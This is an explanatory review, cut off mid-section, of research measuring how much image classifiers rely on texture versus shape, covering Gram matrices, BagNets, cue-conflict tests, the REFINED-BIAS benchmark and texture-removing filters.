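# Measuring how much image classifiers rely on texture, and what texture datasets miss

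## What texture is, and what relying on it can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra", "teapot" or "tabby cat". It can use several kinds of visual information, or cues, to choose the label, including the object's outline, parts, colour and surface pattern, which is called texture. Researchers have argued for years about how much classifiers depend on texture, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "texture" and "depend".

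Most of the experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. Further filters then work on those maps, and pooling steps shrink the grids, so a number deep in the network depends on a much larger area of the picture (its receptive field) than a number near the start. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes the original vision transformer, which instead cuts the picture into patches of 16×16 pixels, adds a code for each patch's position, and passes the patches to layers that exchange information between them.

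In both designs, the layers between the picture and the answer are called hidden layers. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that they add up to one. Papers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose true class is among the five most probable.

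### Three working definitions

Texture has no universally accepted definition. In *From BoW to CNN*, a survey of two decades of texture research, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe it as the spatial organisation of basic elements, from random to perfectly regular. They acknowledge that the word's meaning depends on the task.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that keeps repeating within patches of various sizes, such as honeycomb or the weave of a dishrag. It defines shape as geometry that does not repeat, which can be global, like a silhouette, or local, like a distinctive part. For example, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, so only their local shape distinguishes them.

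In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) define texture to include both repetition and high-frequency variation, meaning brightness that changes over a few pixels. Including this fine detail is practical because a smoothing filter can reduce it and simple formulas can check how much is left. Burgert and colleagues use the variance of brightness inside small windows and the share of the image's energy at high spatial frequencies.

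*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are stationary. Measurements in one corner come out about the same as in another, though no element has to repeat exactly.

Honeycomb fits all of these definitions, but other images fit only some. Broad deckchair stripes repeat and have stationary statistics, but mild smoothing does not remove them. Film grain is stationary and full of fine detail, but has no recurring motif. The crisp edge of a black silhouette has a lot of high-frequency energy, but no one would call it a texture. So a study that smooths images and a study that collects repeating patterns may reach different conclusions about the same network without either being wrong.

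### The Gram matrix

The statistical definition has an exact form, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced. Take one layer of a CNN and write F<sub>ik</sub> for the response of filter *i* at position *k*. The Gram matrix multiplies the responses of two filters at each position and adds up the products:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

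Dividing the sums by the number of positions turns them into averages and changes nothing else that matters here. Suppose a layer has two filters and four positions.

| Filter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (vertical edges) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (dark spots) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Then G<sub>11</sub> = 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, G<sub>22</sub> = 9 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 11, and G<sub>12</sub> = 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 7. Reordering the four columns changes only the order in which the products are added, so the matrix stays the same. In this sense, it discards where things are, but it still records what occurs together. If only the spots move, so that the second row becomes 0, 3, 1, 1, then G<sub>12</sub> drops from 7 to 1 while the other two entries stay the same.

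Gatys and colleagues make a new sample of a texture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of the original. When they did this with a photograph of an ordinary scene, small regions came out intact but the overall arrangement was lost. Matching deeper layers kept larger regions intact, because each position in a deep layer summarises a large receptive field. "Position-free" therefore means that the Gram matrices discard position *between* receptive fields, though they can still reflect the arrangement inside them.

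The copies also keep some information about location. A yellow box near the bottom left of one source image kept appearing in about the same place in the copies, and the team traced this to feature maps that respond only along the image border. The copies sometimes failed to reproduce very regular structures such as brick walls.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these statistics match what people call texture. The study computed Gram matrices in 12 CNNs for 5,640 photographs, each with one of 47 human texture labels, and used an algorithm to sort the photographs into 47 clusters. Identifying a photograph's label takes about 5.5 bits of information, and knowing its cluster supplied at most about 2.7. Clustering by plain distance is a crude method, and a trained classifier might extract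 more from the same matrices. Still, similar Gram matrices are weak evidence that people would put two images in the same texture category.

### Snake scales

Shape and texture have no fixed border. A single snake scale has an outline, and most people would call it a shape, but several hundred scales together are a texture. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues say that one bottle is an object, while many side by side look like a surface. Welk (2015), in *Graph Entropies in Texture Segmentation of Images*, uses leaves and blossoms as an example. A fine-grained model can describe each leaf as a shape, while a coarser one treats the foliage as texture.

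This affects measurement. One way Burgert and colleagues destroy local shape is to cut the picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffle the pieces. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 37 pixels across. If a snake's scales are 8 pixels wide, every piece still contains whole scales in their original pattern, so they count as texture in this test. If the same snake is photographed from closer, so that each scale is 60 pixels wide, the cuts run through every scale and the scales count as local shape. Smoothing also depends on the size of the scales, but in the opposite direction, since it tends to remove small scales and leave the edges of large ones.

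Burgert and colleagues concede that the features are continuous and interdependent, so no filter perfectly isolates any one of them. Kim and colleagues also call separating texture from leftover shape an open problem.

Local shape also needs its own category, because networks may use it without using global shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that a CNN classified some silhouettes correctly but failed on outlines and glass figurines. They hypothesised that such networks have access to some local shape features but not to global shape. Such a network would look "texture-based" in any experiment that offers only silhouette and texture as options.

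### Four claims that come apart

The titles of the papers by Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues contradict each other, but their measurements need not, because "the network relies on texture" can mean at least four things.

Sufficiency means that a classifier can get the right answer from texture alone. Preference means that it follows texture over shape when the two indicate different classes, as ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly did when Geirhos and colleagues tested them on such images. Reliance means that its accuracy falls when texture is removed. Association is narrower and concerns the link between a particular texture and a particular class, such as stripes and zebras.

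An invented classifier with four classes (snake, zebra, basket and sweater) shows how far these meanings of reliance can diverge. A class gets 3 points if its usual texture is present (scales, stripes, weave and knit, respectively) and 2 points if its shape is present. Polka dots add 1 point to sweater, because many sweaters in the training photographs had dots. Softmax converts the points to probabilities, and the classifier picks the most probable class.

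| Picture | Points | Probability of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a snake | snake 5 | 98% | snake |
| Scales only | snake 3 | 87% | snake |
| Snake with its scales smoothed away | snake 2 | 71% | snake |
| Zebra outline filled with scales | snake 3, zebra 2 | 68% | snake |
| Polka dots only | sweater 1 | 48% | sweater |

Texture is sufficient here, since scales alone give the right answer. Preference for texture is total, because texture's 3 beats shape's 2 whenever they point to different classes. Shape bias, the usual summary figure, is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together, and here it is zero. Reliance on texture, measured by accuracy, is also zero, because the classifier still gets every image right when all textures are smoothed away and shape's 2 beats 0. The classifier also associates dots with sweaters,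 even though dots lose to any shape and no photograph of a sweater needs them to be classified correctly.

Now suppose the points stay the same, but the classifier answers only when the probability exceeds 90%. It still classifies ordinary photographs but gives no answer for scales alone, so texture is no longer sufficient. Smoothed photographs also get no answer, so reliance on texture becomes total. Because none of the conflict pictures get an answer, shape bias is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

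Similar problems arise in real measurements. Kim and colleagues compare a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right with one that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the second makes far more use of both cues. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that a network can reach a high shape bias by suppressing texture, without representing shape any better. Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a network can follow one merely because it is more conspicuous, and may still rely heavily on the other.

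The dotted sweater example also has a real counterpart. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) fed texture photographs to ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and it classified about a quarter of the polka-dotted ones as "bib". They found several dotted bibs among ImageNet's bib images. The model classified scaly photographs most often as "honeycomb" (13.5%) and showed no association between them and any fish or reptile.

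That last result seems at odds with, but does not contradict, one from Burgert and colleagues, who list a rattlesnake and the American alligator among the ImageNet classes with unusually high texture reliance. A network may need the scales to recognize a rattlesnake in a photograph and still not classify scales in general as a rattlesnake. The comparison is also loose, because the two studies used separately trained copies of ResNet-50 and different pictures.

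### BagNets and the case for sufficiency

The classic evidence for sufficiency comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built BagNets, a family of networks that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts beyond a small patch. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, which limits receptive fields to a chosen size of 9, 17 or 33 pixels square. The network computes class scores for each patch separately, averages them over the picture and applies softmax. Because a patch's position makes no difference, a picture of five loose wheels would give the model more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle would.

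Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the picture's area, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Guessing would give 0.5%. The 17-pixel result was level with AlexNet, the CNN that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Geirhos and colleagues reran the models and report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

Results from Gram matrices support the same conclusion. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of a late layer of the CNN VGG-19, and it reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full network. This is weaker evidence for texture than it seems, because receptive fields that late in the network are large enough to cover whole object parts.

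That objection does not apply to BagNets, but a related one does. Brendel and Bethge looked up which image patches gave the most evidence for each class. For flamingos, these patches showed beaks, and for book jackets, the lettering on the cover. For the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, they mostly showed the anglers' fingers. A beak is not a repeating pattern, and its statistics are not stationary. BagNets show that small local features are enough to classify most of ImageNet. Texture in the narrow sense accounts for some of that performance, but the accuracies cannot be used to determine how much.

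Showing that texture is sufficient for classification also doesn't establish how ordinary networks classify images. Brendel and Bethge argue that these networks behave partly like BagNets. VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, scored 90.1% on normal images and 79.4% on versions scrambled by Gram-matrix synthesis. In masking experiments, it showed little interaction between image parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction, so the resemblance to BagNets is weakest in the better classifiers of that time.

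Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested the inference directly. They trained CNNs with small receptive fields, froze them, and trained a second network on top that could combine features from across the whole picture. They then scrambled the positions of the features before the second network, which should not lower accuracy if arrangement is irrelevant. On line drawings, which have no surface texture, the second network raised accuracy a great deal when the first had small receptive fields, and scrambling reduced that gain. On ImageNet the gain was small, and scrambling removed it. Within ImageNet, scrambling lowered accuracy sharply for some classes and hardly at all for others.

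## Making shape and texture disagree to see which one wins

A network's preference between shape and texture shows only when the two point to different classes. They rarely do in ordinary photographs, where an animal shaped like a cat also has a cat's fur. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which class people and networks chose. This cue-conflict test became the standard way to measure texture preference, and later studies mostly reuse its pictures.

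### Building and scoring the pictures

The test has 16 classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The shapes come from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per class, and the textures come from another 48 photographs, three per class. The animal texture photographs mostly show skin or fur filling the frame. A bottle has no comparable skin, so its texture photographs show many bottles side by side. The team replaced any source photograph that at least one of the four networks in the study misclassified.

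Style transfer then merges one photograph of each kind. It passes both through a CNN and stores the deep feature maps of the shape photograph and the Gram matrices of the texture photograph. Next it adjusts the pixels of a new picture until that picture's feature maps and Gram matrices resemble the stored ones. The cat's contours stay roughly where they were because feature maps record position, while the elephant skin spreads over the whole picture because Gram matrices discard most information about position.

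The 160 shapes and 48 textures can be combined in 7,680 ways. The team made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same class (a bicycle's shape with a bicycle texture, for instance), so the team excluded them and analyzed the other 1,200.

The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which are much narrower than the test's 16. The team grouped them with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The score is then

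$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the picture's shape class and its texture class. Answers that match neither drop out, and there are many of them. When Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, reran the test on ResNet-50, 65.8% of the answers matched one of the two cues and shape bias was 21.4%. Out of 1,200 pictures, that is roughly 169 shape answers, 621 texture answers and 410 answers that the score ignores.

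Ten people took the same test. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. (The paper's main text gives 300, but the trial lengths in its appendix add up only with 200.) A burst of visual noise followed, meant to cut short further processing, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told participants there was no right answer.

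### Scores then and now

People chose shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. The result was surprising because many researchers at the time assumed that CNNs recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

The preference for texture depends on the training data as well as the network design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made surface patterns useless for telling classes apart. When they trained a ResNet-50 on these images, its shape bias was 81%.

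Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words, usually have a much higher shape bias than the original CNNs. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) gave the conflict pictures to such models from 2023 and 2024, with the 16 classes as lettered options. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Many of these models process pictures with CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions and has a shape bias of about 60% on its own.

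These scores also depend on the prompt, so a score for a vision-language model means little without the prompt that produced it. Gavrikov and colleagues asked some models to identify the shape or the texture, and had another language model write and revise prompts to push the score either way. Prompts alone moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in how many answers matched either the shape or the texture. They tuned the prompts on the test pictures themselves, so these extremes may not carry over to other pictures. Instructions can shift people's answers too. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people in a control experiment to ignore shape and click on the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

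In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that began blurry, nearly colourless and without faint detail, then gradually cleared up, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. A ResNet-50, a small CNN, tuned for shape this way reached 90%, the highest score in these comparisons, against 34% for one trained on normal pictures. In a related version, simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave 73%, while simulating only the blur gave 41%. Lu and colleagues report the median of the 16 class scores instead of one ratio over all the pictures, so their 90% is not quite comparable with ResNet-50's original 22%. They also took their vision-language scores from Gavrikov and colleagues and did not test newer models on the conflict pictures.

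*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) provides related evidence for models from 2025. It asked vision-language models to name Pokémon from full-colour pictures and from silhouettes. GPT-4.1's score fell from 79.0% on the pictures to 49.5% on the silhouettes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 65.1% to 53.1%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed (27.6% and 27.4%). Silhouettes contain no competing texture, so these results cannot be converted into a shape bias. They also lack colour and inner contours, so the losses cannot all be attributed to texture reliance.

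### Elephant skin from edge to edge

Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, but the object fills only part of it. The cat with elephant skin, for example, also has elephant skin behind it. Wolff and Wolff suspected that this biases the test, so they erased everything outside the object and tested the same ResNet-50 again.

| Change to the pictures | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
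|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

A network that had mostly followed texture now mostly followed shape, without any retraining. When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the original background back in, texture preference rose roughly linearly. The effect of shrinking the object has a similar explanation, since an object at half the width keeps half the length of its contours but only a quarter of its textured area.

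*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* extends the masking test to 86 models, using a version of the score that corrects for accuracy. Removing the background raised scores consistently and substantially. For ordinary models, it raised them about as much as training on repainted images did.

Wolff and Wolff had formed their suspicion using toy images. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on classes that each combined two simple features, such as a coloured circle and a plus sign, then tested it on images that paired features from different classes. The network tended to favour features that covered more pixels, whether they were colours, shapes or patterns. When pixel counts were similar, it showed no strong preference among the three. It was less likely to favour features that varied more within their class or were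 sometimes missing from it.

White backgrounds remove texture, but, as Wolff and Wolff point out, they also give the object a crisp outline. The jump from 21.4% to 66.3% therefore reflects both a weaker texture cue and a stronger shape cue. The landscape version, which has a busier background, is still above 50%.

Earlier experiments without background texture had found the opposite. Baker and colleagues, and later Geirhos and colleagues, filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. According to Wolff and Wolff, both teams found that networks preferred texture, although Geirhos and colleagues reported a weaker preference than with style transfer. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the edge of a leg or an eye, which style transfer keeps and a filled silhouette loses. If they are right, whether ResNet-50 appears to prefer shape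 or texture depends on how much of each the experimenter puts in the picture.

The background cannot account for the whole gap between people and networks, because people saw the same unmasked pictures and still chose shape.

### Shapes inside the texture, and textures nobody recognises

Another problem is that the bottle texture comes from a photograph of many bottles, and some of their outlines can survive style transfer. If a network then classifies the image as "bottle", the test counts this as a texture answer, even if the network recognised the shape of a small bottle.

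Kim and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing results class by class. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, a network's accuracy on the shape cue should track its accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings, and its accuracy on the texture cue should not. Shape accuracy mainly tracked accuracy on the edge drawings, not the silhouettes, and texture accuracy was somewhat related to accuracy on the shape pictures. This is only suggestive, since some classes may be easier in every format, but Kim and colleagues also show individual pictures in which the texture visibly consists of object outlines.

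Style transfer also gives no control over how strong each cue ends up. In one picture, elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues checked that networks could classify the source photographs, but did so before merging them. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the finished pictures. The participants got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures.

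Some of the 95.9% human preference for shape may reflect unrecognisable textures, because a person who cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be can only choose its class by luck.

The icons on the answer screen may also have made people favour shape, because an icon of an elephant shows its outline and little or none of its skin. This is a guess, because Geirhos and colleagues did not compare icons with written labels. The icons could have affected only the human score, since the networks were not shown them.

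### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue, and it can rise even when the network gets worse at using shape. This happened with one form of adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. Kim and colleagues found that the strongest version of this method raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74%. Yet that network did worse than the ordinary one on separate pictures that contain only contours, and also on pictures that contain only texture.

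The *Visual Anagrams* study replaces the ratio with an absolute measure of shape recognition. Its pictures come in pairs made from the same 16 square tiles, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model must classify both pictures correctly to solve a pair, so recognising the tiles is not enough. With nine animal classes, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raise shape bias a great deal but barely change this score. Of two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on class labels solved 24% of the pairs and the one trained on pictures with text solved 78%.

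Lu and colleagues found a similar split when they tested networks on objects hidden in scenes, such as an animal's outline formed by the buildings of a village. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images has a high shape bias, but it identified only 14% of the hidden shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 9%, and the team's own shape-tuned network identified 36%.

Restricting the answers to 16 classes also distorts the counts. Suppose a network's most probable class for a picture with a cat's shape is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbits are not among the 16 classes, so "cat" is taken as the network's answer and counted as a correct identification of the shape. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs correctly identified an average of 4% of shapes and 21% of textures when choosing from the full list of classes, compared with 20% and 30% when choosing from the restricted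 list.

Restricting the list greatly exaggerates how often CNNs recognise these pictures, but it can have a much smaller effect on the final shape-bias ratio. ResNet-50's shape bias is just under 20% with the full list and 22% with the restricted one, so the restriction does not create its preference for texture.

### REFINED-BIAS and its rank formula

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue in a separate picture. Ten of its 20 classes, such as the hourglass and the iPod, have a distinctive shape and little helpful texture. The other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, have a distinctive texture and little helpful shape. Each class has 300 pictures, for a total of 6,000.

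The team's software makes a shape picture by cutting the object out of its background, blurring its interior to suppress texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes a texture picture by cropping small patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranging them. People then removed bad results by hand, although the main findings held when the team skipped this step.

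Scoring uses the full list of classes and gives partial credit for near misses. For each picture, the network's scores put all the classes in order, and the correct class has some rank *r* in that order. The picture earns 1/*r*, and the average over all *N* pictures of one kind is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Take three shape pictures. The network ranks the correct class first for the hourglass, second for the clock and tenth for the iPod.

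| Picture | Rank of the correct class | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hourglass | 1 | 1.00 |
| Clock | 2 | 0.50 |
| iPod | 10 | 0.10 |

Shape sensitivity is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.53, whereas ordinary accuracy would be 0.33. Changes near the top of the ranking affect sensitivity most. Moving the hourglass from first to second place would lower it to 0.37, while moving the iPod from tenth to hundredth would lower it only to 0.50.

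Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. If this network's texture sensitivity were 0.40, its shape preference would be 0.53 / 0.93, or 57%. This ratio has the same weakness as the earlier one, but Kim and colleagues also report the two sensitivities separately.

People find the new pictures much clearer. Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. For texture, it was 0.79 on the new pictures and 0.29 on the old ones. For shape, it was 0.98 on the new pictures and 0.73 on the old ones. The comparison somewhat favors the new set, because raters had to find two classes in each old picture but only one in each new picture.

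ResNet-50, whose texture preference made the original test famous, drops from a texture preference of 0.77 on that test to 0.49 on the new one (0.50 when calculated from the sensitivities in the paper's tables). It therefore handles shape and texture about equally well on the new test's pictures.

BagNets provide a useful check on the contour pictures because their small receptive fields prevent them from using an object's overall shape. The version limited to 9-pixel patches has a texture sensitivity of 0.72 and a shape sensitivity of 0.05. Shape sensitivity rises to 0.10 with 17-pixel patches and 0.24 with 33-pixel patches, as expected if recognizing the contour pictures requires a wider view.

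### Thirty-two ways to train one network

The main validation uses 32 ResNet-50 models, one with basic training and 31 with an additional method. Kim and colleagues predicted how each family of methods should change shape preference, then checked which test's results matched. The *p*-values in the table give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect, and the team counted anything below 0.05 as a real shift.

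| Added training method | Networks | Predicted shift | Old test | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with altered or conflicting texture | 3 | Towards shape | None (*p* = 0.18) | Towards shape (*p* = 0.018) |
| Learning to match altered copies of a picture | 3 | Towards shape | None (*p* = 0.68) | Towards shape (*p* = 0.009) |
| Noise and other texture distortion | 5 | Towards shape | Towards shape (*p* = 0.003) | Towards shape (*p* = 0.010) |
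| Blending pictures or hiding regions | 8 | Towards shape | Towards texture (*p* = 0.0003) | Towards shape (*p* = 0.002) |
| Adversarial training | 12 | None | Towards shape (*p* = 0.00005) | None (*p* = 0.49) |

REFINED-BIAS matches all five predictions and the old test matches only one, but how strongly this favours the new test depends on whether the predictions are right. The prediction that training on conflicting textures will favour shape seems safe. The predictions that blending pictures will also favour shape, and that adversarial training will have no effect, are less obvious, and someone who expected otherwise could read those results as evidence against the new test.

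The sensitivities are more informative than the shifts in shape preference. SimCLR, one of the methods that match altered copies, raised shape preference from 0.50 to 0.58, nearly all because texture sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Shape sensitivity rose only from 0.56 to 0.59. One of the blending methods raised shape preference less, to 0.55, but it raised shape sensitivity to 0.83 and texture sensitivity to 0.67. It clearly taught shape better than SimCLR did, which the preference scores alone would not show.

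The results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with classes that lack such a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four predicted shifts towards shape remained significant, and adversarial training, which should have had no effect, had a significant effect (*p* = 0.006).

### A different question

REFINED-BIAS tests shape and texture separately, measuring how well a network recognises some classes from contours alone and others from texture alone. This is closer to testing whether each cue is sufficient for recognition than to testing which cue the network relies on more when the two conflict.

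The invented snake classifier gives 3 points for scales and 2 for a snake's shape. It ranks "snake" first when given only the scales or only the shape, so both sensitivities would be 1 and its preference an even 0.50. But it also ranks "snake" first whenever scales appear with another animal's shape. ResNet-50's 0.49 is therefore compatible with a strong preference for texture when the two conflict.

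The two sensitivities also come from different classes. Networks aren't tested on recognising a strawberry by its shape or an hourglass by its texture, so the ratio compares results from two separate tests, which may not be equally hard. People scored 99% on the shape pictures and 87% on the texture pictures. Most ImageNet classes are also less clear-cut than these 20, which Kim and colleagues chose because one cue is enough to recognise each.

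Kim and colleagues maintain that the test still measures preference, and more precisely. They argue that a network that ignores a cue it cannot recognise has not really preferred the other one, so researchers should first test how well it recognises each cue on its own. They defend the choice of classes on similar grounds, since ambiguous classes gave mixed and mostly insignificant results. They accept that contour drawings may miss some three-dimensional structure and that more classes would help.

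Their argument is a good reason to distrust a conflict score when one of the cues is unrecognisable, as the textures in the old pictures often are. It does not establish which cue wins when a network can recognise both. Testing that requires putting both cues in the same picture again, masking the background, and checking that each network can identify the shape and the texture separately.

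## Removing texture and measuring the lost accuracy

Researchers can directly measure how much a network relies on texture in ordinary photographs by removing the texture and testing the network again. Conflict pictures can't measure this, only which cue the network follows when cues disagree.

Before they made their conflict pictures, Geirhos and colleagues removed texture by reducing objects to black silhouettes and edge drawings. CNNs recognised far fewer silhouettes than people did, and the gap was wider for the drawings. The team treated the result with caution because the networks had trained only on photographs, and CNNs tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

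Burgert and colleagues use milder filters, most of which leave a photograph still looking like one, and they remove shape and colour as well as texture. They choose a filter for each cue, measure what it removes and what it preserves, then divide a network's accuracy on the filtered pictures by its accuracy on the originals.

### The filters

The main texture filter is the bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour's weight is

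$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{c^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

where *d* is its distance from the pixel and *c* is the difference in colour. Neighbouring scales on a lizard's back have similar colours, so they blend together. The lizard and a bright sky behind it have very different colours, so pixels on one side of the outline count for little on the other, and the outline survives. Burgert and colleagues average over a window 11 or 12 pixels wide, with σ<sub>s</sub> = 75 and σ<sub>c</sub> = 170. At that setting, a neighbour five pixels away loses less than 1% of its weight through distance, so colour does nearly all the work.

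Gaussian blur, the alternative, uses only the distance term, here with σ<sub>s</sub> = 2. A neighbour four pixels away gets 14% of the central pixel's weight regardless of its colour, so the blur softens outlines as well as texture.

The team disrupts shape by shuffling square pieces of the picture, using a 3×3 grid for global shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. An alternative is to rotate each piece in place. They disrupt colour by converting the picture to greyscale or swapping its red, green and blue values.

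### Checking what a filter removes

Burgert and colleagues use two measures of texture. Local variance is the variance of brightness inside windows of 11×11 pixels, averaged over the picture. High-frequency energy is based on the Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of waves. It is the share of energy in waves that repeat more than 11 times across the picture, or waves shorter than about 20 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. They divide each measure by its value for the original picture and cap the result at 1.

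The other two measures track shape. Edge similarity computes how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and compares the resulting edge maps before and after filtering. Gradient correlation compares the direction of the change before and after filtering, correlating the horizontal and vertical changes separately and averaging the results.

Averaging each pair gives a texture score and a shape score, where 1 means unchanged. The team computed both scores on 800 ImageNet photographs.

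| Filter | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means (averages similar-looking patches) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur (a plain average) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Rotated pieces, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Shuffled pieces, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

No smoothing filter removes most of the texture and leaves shape alone. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter as the best compromise.

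### Twenty people and a dozen networks

The main experiment used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 everyday classes, such as airplane, cat and oven. Twenty people took part. Each person saw only one version of a given photograph, as briefly as in the conflict test. They then picked "not clear" or one of the 16 classes, which were shown as written names instead of icons.

For networks, the team added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each everyday class and counted an answer as correct only if the total for the image's true class exceeded 50%. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

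| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

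Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently texture-biased. They also found that this reliance depends on training, since a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed from the images. Of the models tested, CLIP came closest to humans.

An earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they disrupted the global shape of objects but preserved local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while CNNs gave the same labels as before. When they changed the local contours instead, the CNNs' accuracy collapsed, but people had no difficulty.

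The same table shows that networks depend on texture much more than people do. With the bilateral filter, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the plain ResNet-50 lost about 20%, slightly more than it lost when global shape was removed from the images.

### Photographs, tissue samples and farmland

ImageNet classes are mostly objects, which have outlines and parts. To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and remote sensing (views of the ground from above). The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the team corrected for guessing:

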